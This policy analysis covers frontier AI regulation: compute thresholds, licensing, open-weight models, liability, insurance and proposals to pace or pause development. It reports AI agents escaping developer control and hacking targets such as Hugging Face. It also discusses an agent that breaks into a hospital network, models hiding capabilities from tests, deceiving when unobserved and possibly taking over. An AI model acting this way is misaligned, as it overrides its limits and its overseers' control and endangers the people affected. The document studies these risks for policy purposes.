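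It is also unclear how much power Anthropic's draft would take away from other officials. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft bars any agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, but Cimino says it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the section on state laws, which Cimino called "not precise enough", but has made no such promise about the trigger.

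### Which models a rule would cover

Executive Order 14110 introduced the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 as a trigger for reports to the government. No model known at the time had reached it. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because even a small model of that kind might help design a pathogen.

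California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped the cost requirement, and it counts operations from later rounds of training as well as the first. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations and also lets the Commission designate models below that level.

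Legislators liked training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts and because, in 2023, more compute usually meant a more capable model. The second reason has weakened. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and said that public estimates of the models' training compute had usually been too high.

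*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could match the abilities of a 2023 model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is 216 times less compute (6 × 6 × 6). This is a rough guide, because progress is uneven and some improvements may work only in large models. But a licence requirement that applied above 10²⁶ operations would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026.

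The problem already affects SB 53. A large developer that has trained even one model above the threshold must publish a safety framework, but it must summarise risks at release only for models that are themselves above the threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, and the legislature would then have to act on them.

Policymakers have tried three other ways to decide who is covered. The state laws reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, while the Great American AI Act draft would have set a threshold of $50 million for all frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July FRONTIER Act also used spending on AI research. The June executive order relies on a classified test of hacking ability.

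| Measure | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Known before training | An efficient model with dangerous abilities |
| Revenue | Easy to check | A rich laboratory that has not sold anything yet |
| Research spending | Covers a laboratory without sales | A cheap copy of an expensive model |
| Capability | Closest to the actual danger | Dangers outside the test, or abilities that a model hides |

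Capability is the best guide to whether a model needs approval, but nobody can measure it before the model exists. A law could use research spending to decide which companies must submit their models, then use capability tests to decide which models need a licence. A company's total computing power might also work as a test for which companies to cover, though computing power has become a poor test for single models. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company needs a great deal of it to find the improvements that make its next model cheap to train.

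### Delay, small companies and political abuse

Licensing delays good models along with dangerous ones, and these delays can harm the public as well as AI companies. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems as well as help a criminal attack them. The delays in 2026 were short. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch within two weeks of its limited preview. But those were informal decisions about a few models, and a legal process with applications and appeals would probably take longer. The regulator could reduce the harm by letting vetted defenders use a model while it considered a wider release.

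Large companies can also spread the cost of lawyers and tests over far more customers than small ones. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that it would cover only what Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, called "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he argued that tying coverage to large research budgets would spare start-ups. That is a good answer while dangerous models are expensive to build. But if improving algorithms keep making them cheaper, the rule will eventually have to cover smaller developers or miss some dangerous models, and the objection about small companies will be harder to answer.

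The potential for abuse is a more serious objection, because a company that needs permission for every release has a strong reason to please whoever grants it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but withholds it from the Democrats, and a president who holds back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family has invested. The federal government's dispute with Anthropic makes these fears more plausible. The Defense Department has been fighting in court to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, while the same government decides when Anthropic's models may be released.

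The Center nevertheless accepts that the government may need to stop a model temporarily. It wants Congress to require public disclosure of any restriction, guarantee access to the courts and perhaps give itself the power to overturn a decision. An emergency order that takes effect at once but expires after a fixed period would fit this approach. It would give the government time to prevent an attack, but an official with a grudge could not use it to keep a model off the market for long without evidence. Federal courts already issue similar temporary orders without hearing the other side, and these normally last no more than 14 days unless the judge extends them.

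Courts are less useful when officials make the opposite error and approve a dangerous model, because no company will sue to overturn its own approval. The public may also trust a model more because it is licensed, and the developer can cite the licence when something goes wrong. A licensing law would need a way to reopen a decision when new evidence appeared, which is a reason to have an emergency power even where every model needs a licence.

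### Open-weight models

In an emergency, a government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Users can also remove such a model's safeguards by training it further. Approval before release is therefore much more valuable for open-weight models than for others, because it is a government's last chance to prevent their spread.

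But American approval would not bind developers in China, who make the best open-weight models. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, The Record described a report of 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairs of two House committees. American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, are adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs warned that removing these models later would take years.

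A licence that discouraged American companies from publishing their weights could increase this reliance. It would also deprive researchers of American models that they can study without asking permission. To limit these effects, the government could require approval only for models with specific dangerous abilities, such as expert help with biological weapons. Ordinary businesses such as Airbnb don't need a model that can explain how to grow a virus, so this should leave them plenty of American models. The rule would be difficult to apply because general scientific skill overlaps with skill at making weapons.

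The House chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. Congress could also forbid American cloud companies to host unlicensed models. These rules would protect businesses from hidden flaws in the software they depend on, but a terrorist could still download a Chinese model and run it on private machines. The leading Chinese models are some months behind the American frontier. If that gap lasts, an American licensing requirement could delay the open release of a dangerous ability by that long, but could not prevent it unless China adopted a similar rule.

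## Legal liability and insurance for AI harm

Under a pure liability rule, a developer can release a model without anyone's permission but has to pay if the model hurts people. A company that expects to pay for deaths has a financial reason to prevent them. It can choose whether to spend the money on testing, monitoring or a later release, and it usually knows better than an official which would help most. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 2%. It saves the company $30 million on average (3% of $1 billion), so even a company that cares only about profit should buy it.

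Liability gives developers the strongest incentive to prevent loss of control, where their own product does the harm. It gives them less reason to prevent misuse, because courts often treat the criminal's deliberate act as the cause. In a statement to senators, the Institute for Law & AI warned that existing law would do too little to discourage malicious and criminal misuse. Liability has even less effect on military AI, because American law bars most claims over the armed forces' combat activities.

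### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

Suppose a drug wholesaler uses an AI agent to find out which medicines hospitals are short of. To get the answer, the agent breaks into a hospital's network and disables its systems. Three patients die, and repairs cost $20 million. At $10 million per life, the total loss is $50 million.

If the families and the hospital sue the developer for negligence, they must show that it owed them a duty of care, that it failed in that duty, and that this failure caused the harm. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. The developer might argue that it owed no duty to people who never used its product. The families and the hospital could answer that a break-in was foreseeable after the incidents of 2026.

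Learned Hand, an American judge, gave a formula for negligence in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. If $1 million of monitoring would have cut the chance of the hospital accident by ten percentage points, it would have prevented $5 million of expected harm, so the developer was negligent to go without it.

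Under strict liability, the families of people killed by an AI system can win without showing that the developer was careless. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to defective products, though in product cases the plaintiff must still prove the defect. A court judging carelessness can tell whether a company ran a standard test, but it can't easily tell whether the company should have done another year of research or not built the system. A strictly liable company pays in either case, so it has a reason to consider those choices too. But it also pays for accidents that no reasonable effort would have prevented, which may discourage useful products whose benefits go mostly to other people.

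Punitive damages are money awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. A jury could probably award punitive damages if the developer's managers had seen records of earlier break-ins and knowingly ignored the danger, but could not do so for an honest mistake.

### What existing law covers

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, or how to divide blame between the developer and a customer who instructed an AI agent.

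Most precedents so far come from cases about chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a court accepted that a chatbot app could be a product and let a design-defect claim proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to consumers. The lawsuit's ten counts include negligence, product liability and public nuisance, and the state wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

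An AI agent might also hack a company that has no contract with the agent's developer. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a company that spent millions investigating the break-in might recover less easily than the families of the dead patients. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, targets intentional access, and prosecutors would struggle to show that a developer intended a break-in it didn't expect.

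### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. State officials had already decided that OpenAI did not have to report the attack under SB 53. Bonta's case relies on much older and more general law. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), he accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance and of breaking the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices.

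To prove deception, the state must show that OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to mislead the public. It doesn't have to show that anyone died or lost money. Bonta says that OpenAI promised strong safeguards while it removed protections from models in testing, and that the company told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

The nuisance claim looks harder to prove. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as public health or safety. The state must link that interference to OpenAI's conduct. Bonta argues that OpenAI endangered critical infrastructure and the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and his office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). But the attack injured nobody,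 and a court may doubt that a break-in at one company interfered with a public right. Earlier rulings offer support to both sides. A California appeal court held in 2017 that paint companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply public nuisance law to the sale of opioid painkillers.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. That would be a weak defence in a negligence case, because a court can decide that a whole industry has been careless. Judge Learned Hand did so in 1932, when he held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios that few of their competitors carried.

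The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of eighty losses of control counts as one, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If each misleading statement to each customer counts separately, the total could be enormous. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of hundreds of thousands of communications.

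Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). An order to change how OpenAI contains its models during tests would probably do more to prevent deaths than the penalties. But it would bind only OpenAI, and a contested case could take years.

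### Proposals for new liability rules

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The hospital case fits this description well, because the hospital had not hired the agent and nobody had told the agent to break in. If the wholesaler had ordered the attack, the action would have been intended, and the clause might not apply. A hospital harmed by an agent it had bought might not count as a third party, and might have to rely on its contract or on ordinary product law.

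Stan reported that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This would settle whether a developer owes anything to strangers, but only for catastrophes, and three deaths would probably not qualify. One of the negotiators, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats, so the duty might not extend to agents that escape control. Victims would also gain little if only a federal agency could enforce the duty.

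The Future of Life Institute (2026) went further in a model bill for state legislatures, published in July. The bill would treat frontier AI development as an ultra-hazardous activity when a model causes catastrophic harm, and make the developer strictly liable for all the harm. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that a model "acted on its own". The bill exempts start-ups, university researchers and users, so the wholesaler would owe nothing under it. The institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), would clarify when a frontier model counts as defective, which matters more for accidents on the scale of the hospital's.

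Other bills in Congress deal with narrower problems. The AI LEAD Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Dick Durbin, would let individuals and state attorneys general sue over defective AI systems in federal court. A company that only uses a system could leave the case if the developer is available and solvent (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). The bill would also require foreign providers to register an agent in the United States, which would make it easier to sue them but not necessarily to collect damages. Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue the developers of AI agents that harm them (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents that would add criminal liability for the agents'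 developers and operators (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 1 October 2026).

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove negligence. If a developer had broken a safety duty and the breach had probably influenced what the system did, courts would have presumed that the breach caused the harm unless the developer showed otherwise. In the hospital case, the families would not have had to trace the agent's decision through the developer's technology. Courts could also have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

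A revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap by treating software as a product and making manufacturers strictly liable for defects that kill or injure people. It applies to products that go on sale after 8 December 2026, but not to prototypes that a company never puts on the market or into service. The incidents of 2026 revived the debate over who should pay for harm during testing. In October, Jahangir (2026) discussed the gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

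### Losses larger than any company

All of these proposals assume that the developer can pay. Its shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so once damages exceed that amount, a larger disaster does not increase the threat of a lawsuit. The table shows how much of the loss a developer worth $1 trillion could cover if each death is valued at $10 million.

| Deaths | Loss | Share the company could pay |
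|---|---|---|
| 50 | $500 million | All |
| 100,000 | $1 trillion | All, but nothing would be left |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 10% |
| 10 million | $100 trillion | 1% |
| Everyone, about 8 billion | $80 quadrillion | None, because no court would be left to order it |

Suppose a $5 billion safeguard would lower the chance of the disaster with 10 million deaths by 0.1 percentage points. It would prevent $100 billion of expected harm, so society should want the company to buy it. But the company stands to lose only $1 trillion, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected loss by just $1 billion. A company guided only by liability would not buy it. The problem is worse for a small developer. One worth $1 billion could pay for only 100 deaths, but it could publish an open-weight model that thousands of strangers use.

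The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill applies only to catastrophic harm, where the developer is most likely to go bankrupt. Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win their cases, but they may not be paid in full if the developer doesn't have enough money.

Criminal penalties and personal liability for executives partly avoid the limit set by a company's assets, since executives can be imprisoned even if the company can't pay. But these penalties still come after the harm. Executives would also die in an extinction, which already gives them a stronger reason for caution than any court could. If they take the risk anyway, they presumably think it is very small or expect a competitor to take it first.

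### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, proposed a way around the limit in 2024. A court cannot collect after a vast disaster, but it can collect after a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. Weil would have it add punitive damages for the larger harm that the developer risked, even if nobody acted maliciously. In a simple form, the award is

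D = p × L / q

Here p is the chance that the developer's conduct would lead to the large disaster, L is the loss in that disaster, and q is the chance that the same conduct would lead to a smaller accident that ends up in court. Suppose that releasing the wholesaler's agent carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster with 10 million deaths, for an expected loss of $10 billion. If it also carried a 50% chance of a smaller accident such as the one at the hospital, the punitive award should be $20 billion. The developer's expected payment would then be $10 billion, which matches the harm it risked, and a company worth $1 trillion could afford the $20 billion award.

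The method works even for extinction because the payment is made before any harm occurs. At $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of $80 billion.

American courts would probably not allow such an award today. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times compensation are seldom constitutional. The losses at the hospital were $50 million, so that guideline would allow about $450 million, a little over 2% of what the formula requires. A 1993 decision supports Weil's position. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for an actual loss of only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. A statute that set out the formula might have a better chance than a jury acting alone, but the constitutional limit would still apply.

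The calculation also needs a value for p, and experts disagree about such probabilities by a factor of ten or more. If the developer's witness says one in 100,000 and the families' witness says one in 1,000, the award would be $2 billion by the first estimate and $200 billion by the second. Jurors would have little basis for choosing between them. A legislature could instead set a cruder but more predictable schedule of awards, with larger sums for incidents in which a model evaded its developer's control or helped with a weapon.

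Weil's plan could also make companies more secretive. Much of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 came from the developers, and a company that might owe $20 billion after disclosing a near miss would be tempted to keep quiet. Legislators could reduce the award for developers that report promptly, much as competition authorities reduce fines for cartel members who confess. Neither measure would help if a dangerous model behaved well until nobody could stop it, because there would be no smaller accident to sue over.

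### Compulsory insurance

Governments already make drivers buy insurance so that victims can collect even if the driver at fault has little money. A similar rule would make AI developers pay every year for a remote danger. Suppose the law required $100 billion of coverage and an insurer put the chance of a total loss at one in 1,000 per year. The premium would be at least $100 million. If better containment halved the risk, the developer would save $50 million a year. With its own money at stake, the insurer could demand inspections or refuse to cover a reckless company.

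But insurers can also pay only a limited amount. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had a little over $700 billion of capital in 2025. If they had used all of it to cover a single AI company, they could have paid less than 1% of the $100 trillion.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent. In 1957 American insurers would offer $60 million of cover per nuclear site, but a government study that year estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which added a government guarantee of $500 million and capped total liability at $560 million, 8% of the estimated property damage. Today each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly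 $16 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about any losses above that.

The cap on nuclear operators' liability is in effect a subsidy, because the public bears the largest losses. But the shared pool gives each operator a reason to worry about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer has considered its ratings when setting premiums. Frontier AI has few enough developers for a similar pool. If six companies each promised $100 billion, they could pay $10 million for each of 60,000 deaths. Each company would also have a reason to object if another neglected safety.

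Japan shows that removing the cap would not be enough. Its law put no limit on the liability of Tokyo Electric, which ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, but required financial cover of only ¥120 billion. Compensation for the 2011 disaster has exceeded ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much. The company could not pay on its own, so the government lent it money and took control of it.

Insurers seem even less sure how to price AI risk than earlier insurers were about nuclear reactors. They usually estimate a risk from past claims, and there have been no catastrophic AI claims. They also rely on accidents being independent of each other. A thousand hospitals are unlikely to burn down in the same week, but a flaw in one widely used AI model could disable all of them at once.

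Some insurers now exclude AI from their policies. Since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use a standard clause, written by the data company Verisk, that removes harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. W. R. Berkley, another American insurer, drafted an exclusion for directors' liability and other policies that applies to almost any use or development of AI. An insurer may exclude AI because it wants to sell that cover separately at its own price, so these clauses don't prove that the risk is uninsurable. Munich Re has insured the performance of some AI products since 2018. But the amounts on offer appear to be small. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, which would pay for 30 deaths at $10 million each, though one person familiar with the policy said the cover was much lower.

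A legislature could start by requiring an amount of cover that insurers will sell, and raise it as they gather claims and test results. A shared pool could cover larger losses. If the legislature demanded $100 billion of private cover at once, probably no insurer would provide it, and the requirement would effectively ban the release of frontier models.

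## Slowing, pausing or banning the most advanced AI

Lawsuits and insurance premiums make dangerous work more expensive, but companies still decide how fast to develop AI. In 2026 a growing number of people, including the head of Anthropic, asked governments to limit that speed. Their proposals have similar names but would stop very different things.

Pacing limits how fast capabilities grow while development continues. A limit on automated AI research is narrower and restricts the use of AI systems to build their successors. A pause temporarily halts some kind of work, usually the training of models above a certain level. A ban on superintelligence prohibits AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks but allows weaker systems. People who support one of these may oppose another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued for pacing and for a limit on automated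 research but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

### From the pause letter to the SAFE AI Act

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. The letter did not include a test for when training could safely resume. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, according to the Office of Sen. Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. No major company stopped, and Musk registered his own AI company that same month.

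The institute's Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 replaced the minimum period with two conditions. Its signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The office of Senator Sanders (2026) quoted both the statement and the 2023 letter in a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. The signatories did not explain who would decide whether scientists agreed, or how much public support would count as strong. The first condition could keep a prohibition in place for decades, because Hinton and Yann LeCun still disagree about the basic danger. A supporter could answer that nobody should build superintelligence while experts disagree about whether it is safe.

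On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The bill would stop advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves it.

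The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than most people do. It covers any system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. If it does qualify, the ban might apply to a product already on sale. The bill's alternative test is whether a system could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". This test is closer to the actual danger but much harder to apply, because nobody can safely run an experiment to find out whether a system could do it.

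Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but the bill lapses when the present Congress ends that month, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump has also resisted calls for more oversight.

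The SAFE AI Act draft contains no ban, but it would let CAISI limit how fast companies develop AI. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with pacing and automated AI research. CAISI could make companies observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as computing power. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it forbid fully automated research. The draft leaves CAISI to choose the numbers, which would be hard for either kind of limit. A cap on test scores would give developers a reason to hide what their models can do. A cap on computing power would be easier to check, but computing power becomes a worse guide to capability as better algorithms get more out of each chip.

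Other proposals focus on automated research. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill from the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have CAISI track how well AI systems can do AI research and let federal evaluators ask companies for their internal figures, but it would not impose any limits.

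| Proposal | What it would forbid | To whom | Until when | Who decides that it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | At least six months | Not specified |
| Superintelligence Statement | Developing superintelligence | Everyone | Scientists agree that it is safe, and the public supports it | Not specified |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Everyone | Permanent | Congress, by repealing the law |
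| Sanders–Casar pause | Advanced AI development | Developers of advanced AI | A new agency has rules and a review process | The new agency, in effect |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Growth beyond set bounds; research with too little human oversight | Frontier developers | No date given | CAISI |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a much more capable new model to build later ones | Frontier developers | 60 to 90 days for each such model | A government agency, which could extend it |

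California may act before Congress does. On 7 December 2026 State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would set two main limits from 1 April 2027. A developer could devote only a certain percentage of its computing power to frontier research. It would also have to wait for a set period before using a new model for that research, but could sell the model to customers in the meantime. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter.

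Because the cap is a percentage, a company that doubled its stock of chips could double its research without breaking the rule, unless officials tightened the cap. The starting date is also ambitious, because California laws normally take effect in the January after they pass, and an earlier start usually needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### Whether AI research is speeding up

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman. The statement does not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that AI systems may soon do most of the work of improving AI, that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them, and that society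 may need extra time for safety work. In September, *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, urged governments to limit this automated improvement of AI, which it calls recursive self-improvement.

The companies' own measurements show that AI is doing more of the research. OpenAI said that the work agents did for each researcher rose elevenfold in five months (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026, *How to govern self-improving AI*). At Anthropic, AI now writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent in early 2025, and leads 26% of research and development work. These figures measure how much work agents do, but a company can run many more agents without improving its models much faster.

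METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, take this to mean that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. They now think that in 2027 a company will probably be able to do better research with AI alone than with the best human team and no AI.

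Even if AI does much of the work, the part that people still do can limit how fast research goes. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go twice as fast. If AI did 90%, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. Slow experiments and scarce chips would keep the real gains lower. Still, this is why a company could see little acceleration for years and then a great deal within months. It is also why a rule requiring human oversight could limit the speed of research. If people had to do a tenth of the work, research could go at most ten times as fast, unless they started approving results without reading them.

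### Whether extra time would make AI safer

Safety work could fall behind if AI research speeds up, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Engineers can tell within days whether a new model writes better code, but it may take months to discover that it deceives people when nobody is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute still does not fully understand why the models it tested in July attacked real targets. If a more capable model arrived every few weeks, researchers might never finish studying one before having to rely on the next. AI could also speed up safety research, but people would have to decide whether to trust results from systems they did not yet know were safe.

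Nobody knows how much time would be enough. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. All three views are informed guesses, but the difference between them matters a great deal for policy, because a country might manage to slow down alone for a year, though probably not for a decade.

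Companies might also waste the time a pause gives them. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have stopped the largest training runs but left researchers free to improve the methods for the next ones. SB 27 would at least require minimum spending on safety and security, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB*. However, a company could meet the minimum by relabeling ordinary product work as safety research.

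The strongest case is therefore for having the option to slow down. There is good evidence that AI now does a substantial share of AI research, and some evidence that this speeds up progress. The evidence that a particular length of delay would make AI safe is much weaker.

### What Anthropic's six-week delay achieved

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text and other data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described the announcement as a sequel to Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment, according to a passage that StanislavKrym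 (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland reported that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The effect is so small because Anthropic postponed a training run without stopping its research. Its staff and existing models can keep testing new methods, and the next model will benefit from what they discover. The company loses only the extra help that the new model would have given during those six weeks. Suppose the new model would make research 5% faster than the current one. Six weeks without it would then set research back by two days (42 − 42/1.05 = 2). If the new model would make research twice as fast,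 the same delay would set research back by 21 days. A delay of a given length therefore slows research more once AI does most of the work.

A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model. Each model starts helping with research late, so the next one arrives late and then has to wait too. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimated the effect if developers kept to such a wait the whole time AI is taking over AI research, and also modelled the longer wait that Amodei proposed for legislation. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the model Lifland used to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence.

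| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-to-90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI can fully automate AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Both sets of estimates come from one model, so their agreement does not confirm either. The AI Futures Project also has a stake in the result, since it wants a pause and thinks Amodei's plan is too weak. But Gould and Bostock's explanation for the small effect is plausible on its own. They say that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hoped for.

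Slowing the research itself would do more. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because it would limit people's experiments as well as the work of AI agents. A cap that covered all the leading companies would also remove their fear of losing ground to one another. Nobody has tested how tight the cap would need to be, and researchers with fewer chips may find ways to learn more from each experiment.

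The number of days gained is also an incomplete measure of Anthropic's decision. A thief cannot steal a model that does not exist yet, so spending six weeks on security before training could prevent a theft that would have given the model to a hostile government. Whether it does depends on what Anthropic changed in those weeks, which outsiders have little ability to check.

### Competitors at home and abroad

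A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to competitors that do not. Several executives have said they would accept a common limit. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were also pausing, and in February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. An American law could solve the problem among American companies by binding all of them, but it would not bind developers in China.

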